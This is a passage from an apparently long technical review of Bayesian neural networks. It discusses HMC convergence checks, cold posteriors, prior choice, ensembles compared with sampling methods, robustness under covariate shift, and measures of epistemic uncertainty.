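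Each of the three chains discarded its first 50 samples and kept the next 240. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. Each sample took about an hour, so a chain took about twelve days. The run was meant only as a reference.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

Nobody has the exact posterior to check the samples against, so researchers compare chains with one another. The usual statistic is R-hat. Take one quantity, such as the probability of "dog" for a particular test photograph, and record its value at every sample of M chains. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues used is approximately

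$$\hat R\approx 1+\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}.$$

Suppose three chains each have a standard deviation of 0.3. If their means are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, R-hat is 1.006, and any one chain would give much the same answer as all three. If the means are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, R-hat is 2.33, because each chain has covered only part of the range. With three chains, a value below 1.1 means that V is less than 7.5% of W.

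Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every predicted probability on the test sets. About 91% of the values for CIFAR-10 and 98% for the film reviews were below 1.1. They found that R-hat was also small for most weights but very large for some, and concluded that the chains sampled from different distributions in weight space.

Other checks suggested that the predictions had settled. With the same amount of computing, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain. Discarding more of the early samples made no visible difference on the film reviews, and on CIFAR-10 the improvement levelled off after discarding about 50.

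With this reference, they could measure how closely methods that need less computation matched HMC. In the table, agreement is the share of CIFAR-10 test photographs for which a method and HMC predicted the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over photographs, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
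|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble matched HMC about as closely as SGLD did, though only SGLD was designed to sample the posterior. Mean-field inference matched HMC less closely, so its failures are weak evidence about exact posteriors. The HMC chains themselves chose different classes for 6% of the photographs, partly because each had a limited number of samples. Differences of a percentage point or two between methods are therefore hard to interpret.

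### What agreement between chains can hide

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that these chains did not sample the posterior. Because many weight settings compute the same function, chains could agree in their predictions without spending the right share of time in each region of weight space. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jumped quickly between regions and spent too long in small ones, where the solutions generalize worse. As support, Bushnaq cites the large R-hat values for some weights.

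Bushnaq became suspicious because the paper seemed to find that HMC generalizes worse than ordinary training, which should be impossible if exact Bayesian updating is the best way to learn from data. But HMC generalized better when the test data resembled the training data. It classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary network, and it also did better on the film reviews. It lost its advantage on artificially corrupted images. Bayesian updating is optimal on average only when the prior and the likelihood describe the data that the network will be used on. Here they described clean images, so a poor result on corrupted ones doesn't show that the sampling failed.

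The suggested mechanism also fits badly with how HMC works. Because of the acceptance test, a chain that has settled down moves from region A to region B as often as from B to A. If A holds 80% of the posterior and B holds 20%, a chain in B is four times as likely to leave as a chain in A is. A chain that crosses often will therefore spend 80% of its time in A, as it should. The proportions are more likely to be wrong when chains rarely cross.

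Suppose each chain stays in the region where it started. If some chains are in A and others in B, and the two regions give different predictions, R-hat for the predictions will be high. If the regions give the same predictions, R-hat will be low, but the wrong proportions won't affect those predictions. They still matter to anyone using the distribution over weights for another purpose. The danger for predictions is that every chain is in B, in which case R-hat will be low but the average will be wrong.

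A high R-hat for the weights doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong, because the chains may differ only in the order of their hidden units.

*MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) gives an example of an error that all chains share. The target distribution is two equal bell curves, far apart. Four chains start in the same curve and never leave it, so they miss half of the distribution. Over 30 repetitions of 20,000 steps per chain, the highest R-hat was 1.0023, well below the usual limit of 1.01.

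To see why, write δ_i for the difference between the distribution of chain i and the target, expressed as a vector, and δ̄ for the average of these differences over C chains. Then

$$\frac1C\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2=\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2+\frac1C\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i-\bar\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error. Comparing chains can reveal their disagreement, which is the last term, but not the error they share.

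Matsui Smola also proves that more checks of this kind can't solve the problem. For any finite list of them, there is a valid sampler and a starting point that pass every check at every finite time while the distribution is still wrong. This is a worst case and doesn't show how often real samplers fail this way. The HMC chains started from different random points, unlike those in the example. But all these points came from one distribution, and the chains could all have missed a region that random starts rarely reach. Izmailov and colleagues concede that such a region might hold most of the posterior.

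### Convergence in recent samplers

Later work has mostly also found that predictions converge before weights do. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found reasonably good mixing in a network's outputs and weaker mixing in its weights. Adjustments that improved the diagnostics for the weights did not appreciably change the predictions.

Network size also affects how well sampling works. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) tested samplers in which a particle follows a smooth path and changes direction at random moments. On a small network, nearly all of them passed the usual checks. On a medium-sized one, the ZigZag sampler's chains agreed with an R-hat of at most 1.04, but their samples were so similar that they were equivalent to only 70 to 170 independent ones, and the paper does not claim full convergence.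 The Boomerang sampler's chains seemed to stay close to the trained network from which they started.

Sommer and colleagues accept that starting their chains from trained networks biases the samples. To check each chain, they split it into four parts and compare the parts. This can show that a chain is still drifting, but not that it has missed a region of the posterior.

Checking one quantity at a time can also miss errors in how the weights vary together. *NFDiag* (2026) addresses this by fitting a flexible distribution to some of a chain's samples and testing whether the rest are consistent with it. In a 250-dimensional cosmology problem, the method detected chains that had not fully converged, although the conventional statistics suggested they had. The image classifier in the HMC study has about 270,000 weights, so it is unclear whether the method would help there.

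### The argument that vague priors are useless

Even perfect sampling would not help if the posterior favoured bad networks. Gelada and Buckman argue that it may well do so. They consider a simple case without label noise, in which a function has likelihood 1 if it fits every training example and 0 otherwise. Let f be a function that generalizes well. Now add some wrongly labelled examples to the training set D and train a network to fit everything, which large networks can do. The result, g, also fits D perfectly, but it fails elsewhere. Both functions have likelihood 1, so Bayes' rule gives

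$$\frac{p(f\mid D)}{p(g\mid D)}=\frac{p(f)}{p(g)} .$$

The data have not changed the odds between f and g, so if the prior gives them equal probability, the posterior does too. A larger training set would rule out this g, but other functions would fit the larger set and fail on different inputs. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic". Under a prior like this, the network's predictions would remain uncertain for every input outside the training set, however large that set was.

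They suspect that the usual bell-curve priors are of this kind. Such a prior gives similar density to nearby weight settings, and training moves the weights only slightly from their random start, whether the labels are right or wrong, so good and bad solutions would have similar prior density. They suggest that Bayesian neural networks may work in practice only because the approximations are too crude to reach the true posterior. They describe this part of the argument as speculation but say it is up to the method's supporters to show that their priors are good.

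Wilson replies that the prior over functions is what matters. A vague prior directly over functions would amount to white noise and indeed be disastrous. But a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, produces a structured prior over functions. The same structure is why ordinary training works.

Wilson and Izmailov add that being able to fit wrong labels is not a defect. They distinguish the range of data sets a model can represent from the probability it gives to each. A good model should give a low but nonzero probability to labels that are pure noise. They report that the evidence p(D) was much higher for data with correct labels than for data with altered ones, although the network could fit both.

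Gelada and Buckman's formula is correct, so the dispute is about the size of p(f)/p(g). If functions that generalize have a thousand times the prior probability of the bad functions that also fit D, they have 99.9% of the posterior. Similar density at two points in weight space doesn't determine this ratio, because the probability of a function also depends on how large a region of weights computes it.

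The HMC study is the best available test of the suggestion that the method works only because of bad approximations. It used vague Gaussian priors and came closer to the posterior than earlier work, so if those priors were generalization-agnostic, its predictions should have been poor. They were better than those of ordinary training, which counts against the suggestion, though someone who doubts that HMC reached the posterior could still believe it.

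### How much the choice of prior matters

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior's variance. A very small variance hurt performance because it held the weights too close to zero, but a wide range of larger values worked about equally well, and all beat ordinary training. They suggest that with a large variance, nearly every sampled network is overconfident, but that their average can still be well calibrated because the networks are confident about different answers. For some test photographs, the predicted probability of the correct class did swing between near 0 and near 1 from one sample to the next.

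The shape of the prior made little difference. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, whose heavier tails allow more large weights. Each figure comes from a single chain of 80 samples, so the results don't reliably rank the priors.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same with seven approximate methods on three image collections. Switching between four families of priors had little effect, even though the families differ greatly in how many large weights they allow. They note that Fortuin and others had earlier improved results by using heavy-tailed priors with a sampler. Cruder methods may hide the effect of the prior. Neither study tested priors designed directly over functions, although Wilson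 and his critics agree that beliefs should be expressed that way.

### Cold posteriors

A more direct challenge to the posterior came from experiments in which deliberate departures from Bayes' rule improved the predictions. Raise the product of likelihood and prior to the power 1/T:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

The number T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as repeating every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at its highest peak.

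In the earlier example with settings A and B, the posterior odds were 2 to 1 and the average prediction was 0.7. At T = 0.5, the odds become 4 to 1 and the average rises to 0.78. At T = 0.1, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the average prediction is almost exactly A's 0.9.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a sampler related to SGLD to compare temperatures. They tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on the film reviews, both of which the HMC study later adopted in slightly altered form. At T = 1, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, but lowering the temperature helped a great deal. The image classifier improved at temperatures below 0.1 and still beat ordinary training at T = 0.0001, which amounts to counting every photograph 10,000 times. On the reviews, the best temperatures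 were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

They also found that earlier researchers had often cooled their posteriors, sometimes through a programming mistake, and they knew of no published deep network that performed well at T = 1. They questioned the use of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

Wenzel and colleagues considered the sampler, the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. They thought the sampler was unlikely to be the cause because it passed checks on the simulated motion and agreed closely with HMC on artificial data generated from the model's own prior. Results on that data were best at T = 1, as theory predicts when the model is right, so the problem seemed to lie in how the model fits real data.

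### Why cooling helps

Data augmentation explains much of the result on photographs. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' program with and without augmentation, and with two kinds of normalization.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | on | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Per photograph | on | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | off | 86.9% | 85.2% |
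| Per photograph | off | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped when augmentation was on and hurt when it was off. With augmentation, the network learns from many versions of each photograph, but the formula for the posterior still counts each photograph once. Cooling gives the extra versions some weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nabarro and others found in 2022 that cooling can still help when augmentation is built into the model in a principled way, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

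The sampler's settings seem to have affected the results on the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same program with its default settings and reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with about 81% in the original paper. When they used HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. Samplers that use mini-batches and large steps tend to spread too widely, as the one-weight example showed, and cooling can offset this.

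The likelihood may also be wrong. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in standard image collections. Most people would expect a second annotator to give a CIFAR-10 photograph the same label as the first, but the model assigns a substantial probability to a different one. Suppose a collection includes only photographs on which five annotators agreed. If a network gives the label probability p, the probability that all five independently choose it is p⁵. Using p in the likelihood counts the label only once and understates the evidence. The likelihood should use p⁵ instead, which corresponds to tempering it with T = 0.2.

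Sommer and Rügamer conclude that the effect comes largely from augmentation and the choice of likelihood, not from a flawed target distribution. But the likelihood and the prior together define the target. If the likelihood is wrong about how reliable the labels are, the posterior is wrong in the sense that Wenzel and colleagues suspected, although a bad likelihood is easier to correct than a bad prior.

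Approximate inference can produce the cold posterior effect by itself. Cheng and colleagues used no data augmentation and tried temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Mean-field inference still improved markedly as the temperature fell. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results, and methods that push ensemble members apart were much less sensitive to temperature. The study didn't include HMC or temperatures above 1, and it selected training settings by accuracy alone.

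Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, offer an explanation for the mean-field result: the fit can make predictions too uncertain. This is compatible with the earlier finding that mean-field fits are too narrow. In the earlier example with two strongly correlated weights, the fit made the variance of their sum far too small. But it gives their difference a variance of 0.04, twice the true value of 0.02, so predictions that depend on the difference will be too uncertain. Cooling sharpens these predictions, but it also shrinks the variance of the sum, which was already too small.

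The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures went with better performance in simple video games, where a Bayesian network learned to predict the rewards of its moves.

### Choosing a temperature

Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to tune the temperature on validation data before working on the prior. The result is no longer the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, but that alone would not be a reason to reject it under the argument in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022). The classic arguments that a rational reasoner must follow Bayes' rule apply only to exact inference, which nobody performs in a large network, and they give no way to rank approximations. Farquhar proposes judging each approximation by how useful its results are for decisions in a given application.

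By that standard, the choice of temperature depends on what the user needs. In the example with settings A and B, the mutual information between the label and the weights is 0.27 bits at T = 1 and about 0.001 bits at T = 0.1. Cooling improves the prediction if A is right, but it also removes nearly all the epistemic uncertainty that was supposed to warn the user that B might be right. Someone who tunes the temperature for accuracy and then relies on the spread of the samples as a warning has also set how sensitive that warning is, without testing it.

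## How the methods compare on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test uncertainty estimates by running several methods on the same data and checking how well the estimates identify mistakes or unusual inputs. On data like the training set, ensembles usually beat a single network, while Bayesian approximations that need less computation often don't. Careful sampling can beat both, but it seldom does when every method gets the same computing power. On corrupted images, the most accurate sampler anyone has run did worse than ordinary training. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data don't constrain its weights, so the sampler draws them from the prior, and they add noise to the prediction when corruption brightens that pixel.

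### Ensembles against cheap approximations

Hofman and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison in November 2026, testing 23 methods with probly, a software package they built. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet and trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble had ten members, and each prediction from the mean-field Bayesian network used 100 samples.

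One test was selective prediction. Its score is the accuracy on the cases a program keeps, averaged over all referral rates.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 |

The ensemble came first on both, but it beat a single network by less than a percentage point, and the two did not use equal compute. On ImageNet, single models took about 3 hours to train on one processor and ensembles about 25. The benchmark does not include a larger single network trained for 25 hours. The score also rises with accuracy, so an ensemble that gets more answers right will score higher even if its uncertainty estimates are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

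The starting conditions also differed between the two data sets. On ImageNet, all ten ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them less varied, as it did with reward models. The Bayesian network's prior was centred on those weights, so it contained a lot of information from pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the prior was centred on zero, and the Bayesian network performed worse than the single network.

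Hofman and colleagues also let each method choose which examples to have labelled next, and averaged its accuracy over the rounds. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scored 0.843. A single network scored 0.815 when it picked the examples on which its two leading classes were closest, and 0.794 when it picked at random. An ensemble picking at random matched the single network's 0.815, so much of the ensemble's lead came from better predictions rather than better choices of examples. On a synthetic table with five classes, a single network picking at random scored 0.875, compared with 0.857 for the ensemble and 0.435 for the mean-field network. The mean-field network's low score suggests that it predicted badly from few labels, whichever examples it chose.

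The methods used much closer amounts of compute in a test from chemistry. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, which replaces a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. They compared an ensemble of five networks with a mean-field variational network and a "radial" one, in which a single random number sets how far all the weights move from their means. For 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, each network had only 2,642 weights and also learned the forces on the atoms. For QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules, each had 38,105 weights.

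Errors in the table are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which can fall below zero because the predictions are probability densities, which can exceed one. The calibration error measures the gap between how often the stated intervals should contain the true value and how often they do. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Method | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Loss | Calibration error |
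|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Ensemble | 6 | 9 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| | Mean-field | 21 | 39 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| | Radial | 21 | 38 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20% | Ensemble | 35 | 291 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| | Mean-field | 54 | 259 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| | Radial | 77 | 466 | 58 | 0.05 |
| QM7 | Ensemble | 7.1 | 15.2 | −4.3 | 0.14 |
| | Mean-field | 7.7 | 13.3 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 7.5 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

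On the full titanium dioxide dataset, training took 1.3 hours for the whole ensemble, 1.2 for the mean-field network and 0.9 for the radial one. Predicting on the test set took the ensemble 0.03 seconds and the other two more than 0.6, because they drew 20 samples each. The ensemble had lower mean error and higher log-likelihood throughout, with about the same training time and much faster predictions. Farris and colleagues had written the Bayesian software themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favour the ensemble.

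The Bayesian networks did better on some measures of large errors. On QM7 their root-mean-square errors were lower, and with a fifth of the titanium dioxide data their force errors were 1.4 to 1.7 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 2.6 for the ensemble. Farris and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which discourages extreme weights. But on QM7 the ensemble's uncertainty tracked its errors much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.15 and 0.11 for the Bayesian networks.

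The radial network trained on a fifth of the data has the lowest calibration error in the table but by far the highest loss. Calibration error depends on how often the truth falls outside an interval, while the loss, a negative log-likelihood, also depends on how far outside it falls. A miss of 100 standard deviations adds 5,000 to the loss for that prediction, so about ten such misses among the 781 test structures would account for the average loss of 58.

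### Sampling against ensembles

Mean-field inference is a weak stand-in for the posterior, so these results say little about better approximations. Sommer and Rügamer collected comparisons in which sampling comes out ahead:

| Network and data | Baseline | Log-likelihood, baseline | Log-likelihood, sampling | Accuracy, baseline and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 | 90%, 91% |
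| Vision transformer, 22 million, Imagenette | Ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 | 77%, 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million, CIFAR-10 | One network with averaged weights | −0.56 | −0.31 | not given |

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sampling raised the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct label from 0.74 to 0.77 in the first row and from 0.37 to 0.46 in the second.

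The first two rows come from Sommer and colleagues and the third from Paulin and others, and each group was testing its own sampler. The table doesn't show whether the baselines had the same computing power. In the first two rows, the sampler's budget includes training the ensemble it starts from. The third row compares many networks with a single network.

Accuracy barely changed, so the gain is in the probabilities. Temperature scaling can produce similar gains, but the table's baselines don't include an ensemble with a fitted temperature. The aerofoil test described earlier did compare the methods at equal running time, but on a far smaller network.

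HMC gives the most favourable result for the posterior on familiar data. Izmailov and colleagues found that it had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, and film reviews, while the two methods had similar calibration errors. On CIFAR-10, HMC used roughly 2,400 times as much computation as the ensemble, assuming each member trained for the usual 500 passes through the data.

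### Results on corrupted images

Many people turn to Bayesian methods because they expect them to cope with change. Ovadia and others set the pattern for testing this in 2019, with images corrupted by noise, blur and the like. Dropout, mean-field inference and ensembles did well in tests of this kind, which encouraged the view that a better approximation to the posterior would do better still. (Later work moved to shifts that arise in practice: *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) used WILDS, a collection of real-world data sets.)

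The HMC study used the 2019 set-up, with the same 16 corruptions at five intensities, but found the reverse, with HMC performing worst of the methods tested. Ensembles and SGLD were consistently more robust than HMC, and at high intensities even a single ordinary network did better.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain this. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. The paper gives pixelated images as a striking case. At the strongest level of pixelation, HMC classified 44% correctly and the ordinary network 69%, although HMC had led by more than five percentage points on clean images.

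They repeated the comparison with small networks, using a single HMC chain of 100 samples (the first ten discarded) and an ensemble of ten. On handwritten digits with added fog or extra brightness, a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions of that convolutional network scored nearly 20 points lower than the ordinarily trained one. The Bayesian versions did best, however, on digits that had been shifted, rotated or stretched. On a second collection of everyday photographs, the Bayesian network also beat a single network, though it lost to the ensemble.

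### One pixel that was always dark

Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with brightness x = 0, in every training image. Let w be the weight from this pixel to one hidden unit, and let v stand for all the other weights. The unit outputs max(0, a + xw), where a is the contribution from the rest of the image. During training x is always 0, so w has no effect on any output and the likelihood depends only on v. If the prior treats w as independent of v, Bayes' rule gives

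$$p(w,v\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid v)\,p(v)\,p(w)}{p(D)}=p(v\mid D)\,p(w).$$

The distribution of w after training is exactly the prior, and more images of the same kind will never narrow it.

Suppose the prior for w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a = 1. On an ordinary image, the unit outputs 1 in every sampled network. If noise raises the pixel to x = 1, the unit outputs 0, 1.2 and 2.8 in sampled networks with w = −1.5, 0.2 and 1.8, respectively. In ordinary training with weight decay, the penalty pulls w to zero because w does not improve the fit, so the unit still outputs 1 on the noisy image.

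The random contributions don't cancel when the networks are averaged, because the ReLU cuts off negative values and keeps positive ones. Averaged over the prior, the unit's output is 1.08. The error from one pixel is small, but digit images have many such pixels around the edges. If 100 of them light up to the same brightness, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 10, and the unit's average output rises to 4.5. A second unit with a = −1, which should output 0, averages 3.5. The later layers then receive values far outside the range on which they trained. In a model that is linear in its weights, the errors would cancel, and the average prediction would equal that of the single best setting.

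Black pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose instead that two neighbouring pixels always had equal brightness in training. Write m for their average and d for half their difference, so that

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=m\,(w_1+w_2)+d\,(w_1-w_2).$$

In training, the two neighbouring pixels are always equal (d = 0), so the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Random noise changes each pixel separately and makes d nonzero, whereas rotating or shifting a picture mostly leaves neighbouring pixels alike. This matches the pattern of failures. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over the image, so a black corner leaves no filter weight unused, but fixed relations between the pixels within a patch still leave some combinations of filter weights unconstrained.

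The follow-up study checked this on the sampled weights. The Bayesian network's first-layer weights had almost exactly the prior's spread along directions in which the training images hardly varied, while ordinary training had set the weights along those directions near zero. Noise added along the 50 least variable directions reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network's. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

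The argument also complicates the common advice to use Bayesian methods when data are scarce. A hundred images of 784 pixels each span at most 100 directions, so the prior alone determines the weights along at least 684 others. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than ordinary training on very small data sets.

### Why cruder methods escape

An ensemble averages networks trained in the ordinary way, with weight decay pushing each network's unused weights towards zero. The ensemble's robustness depends on this, because without weight decay those weights would stay at their random starting values. Dropout and SWAG are close enough to ordinary training to be robust for the same reason.

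The explanation fits some other methods less well. In mean-field inference, a weight that never affects the likelihood appears only in the penalty for departing from the prior, so its best fit is the prior. A fully optimised network should therefore fail as HMC does, and so should SGLD if it samples the posterior accurately. Both performed better than HMC, perhaps because neither had run long enough for the unused weights to spread out. If so, some of the good reputation of approximate Bayesian methods on shifted inputs comes from the inaccuracy of their approximations.

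### Proposed remedies

If the trouble comes from the prior, a different prior should help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one, called EmpCov, that gives the first layer's weights the covariance

$$\alpha\,\Sigma+\varepsilon I,$$

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the prior variance is ασ² + ε. For an always-black pixel only ε remains. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 lit pixels contribute a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10, and the unit with a = 1 goes on outputting 1. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

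EmpCov improved accuracy across the corruptions and brought the Bayesian network close to the ensemble, both with a fully connected network on digits and with a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for test images from another collection. EmpCov alone did little for the convolutional network on digits, which also needed a prior restricting the sum of each filter's weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than an ordinarily trained one.

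Cooling the posterior was a less reliable remedy. In the original HMC study, it made predictions much more robust to noise. In the follow-up, a temperature of 0.01 improved predictions under some kinds of noise but worsened them on brightened and striped digits, with no significant gain on average. Heavy-tailed priors didn't solve the problem either, which makes sense because unused weights that are spread out under the prior stay spread out in the posterior.

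### Detecting an unfamiliar input and predicting well on it

A good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a frog correctly, but a classifier of animals and vehicles should raise an alarm when shown a house number, because no label it knows is correct. The dark pixel shows how one property can help with the second task and hurt the first. When the pixel lights up, networks sampled from the posterior react differently, which makes their average prediction worse, but their disagreement reveals that something has changed. A network that ignores the pixel keeps its prediction and gives no sign of the change. EmpCov also gives up some of this warning for a more stable prediction, which is a good trade if the pixel is only noise and a bad one if it carries meaning that never came up in training.

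HMC's results fit this picture, although the two tasks were tested on different images. HMC detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than an ensemble did. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.857 against the ensemble's 0.853 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.881 against 0.853 when they were house numbers. Specialised detectors built on a single network did better still. One that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

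Hofman and colleagues used the networks from their selective-prediction test to measure detection of unfamiliar inputs. "Near" inputs come from classes that resemble the training classes, and "far" inputs, such as close-ups of textures, look quite different. The scores are AUROC.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
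| The same with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble, scored by range | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

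On ImageNet, the mean-field network was better than the single network at choosing which predictions to withhold but worse at detecting near inputs. Temperature scaling did the opposite, lowering the selective-prediction score from 0.927 to 0.914 while improving detection. The difference was largest for an ensemble on CIFAR-10 whose ten members shared everything except their last layer. It scored 0.994 on selective prediction, above the single network, but its detection AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark used total uncertainty for withholding predictions and epistemic uncertainty for detection. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty depends on how much its members' predictions differ, and members that share nearly all their weights make similar predictions.

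The ensemble appears twice in the table because Hofman and colleagues scored the same ten trained networks in two ways. The usual score is the mutual information. The other takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. On far inputs for CIFAR-10, going from one network to ten raised AUROC from 0.912 to 0.928, and switching to the second score raised it more, to 0.952, with no further training.

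The benchmark results also only partly support the high rating that Gillis and Trappenberg give to distance-aware methods. On CIFAR-10, DDU, which estimates the density of the training features, matched the ensemble, but DUQ scored below an ordinary single network, with 0.857 on near inputs and 0.902 on far ones. DDU's success on ten classes of small photographs did not extend to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, some of them very similar. There it scored 0.681 on near inputs, well below the ordinary single network.

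## What measures of epistemic uncertainty track

Hofman and colleagues computed two scores from the same ten networks, and the scores can't both rank images correctly by epistemic (reducible) uncertainty. The usual interpretation of disagreement among networks could be wrong in three ways. The concept of reducible uncertainty may be confused, mutual information may be the wrong formula for it, or a few networks may give a poor estimate of mutual information. Using more networks would reduce only the last problem.

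### Conflict and ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticize mutual information as a measure of ignorance. They argue that such a measure should be largest when every class probability is equally plausible, and should stay the same when the whole range of plausible probabilities moves without changing width. Mutual information has neither property, as the dog-and-wolf classifier shows.

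| Plausible dog-probabilities | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Evenly spread from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.068 |

People usually take the first row to represent complete ignorance, yet the formula books most of it as aleatoric. The second row gets the maximum score, although the learner there knows something substantial, namely that the photograph is not ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The last three rows have the same width but different scores. (For the range from 0.45 to 0.85 the paper prints 0.08 bits, but the value works out at 0.043,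 so the effect is small except near the edges.)

Mutual information never falls when the plausible probabilities spread out around an unchanged average, because entropy is concave. The paper's objection that it can fail to rise relies on an example that changes the average. Requiring a measure to rise with every such spread also conflicts with the first property. Moving all the probability in the even distribution to 0 and 1 spreads it around 0.5, so a measure that always rises with spread must score the second row above the first. The higher score also makes sense as the value of a label, since one label would identify the true probability in the second row but leave much uncertainty in the first.

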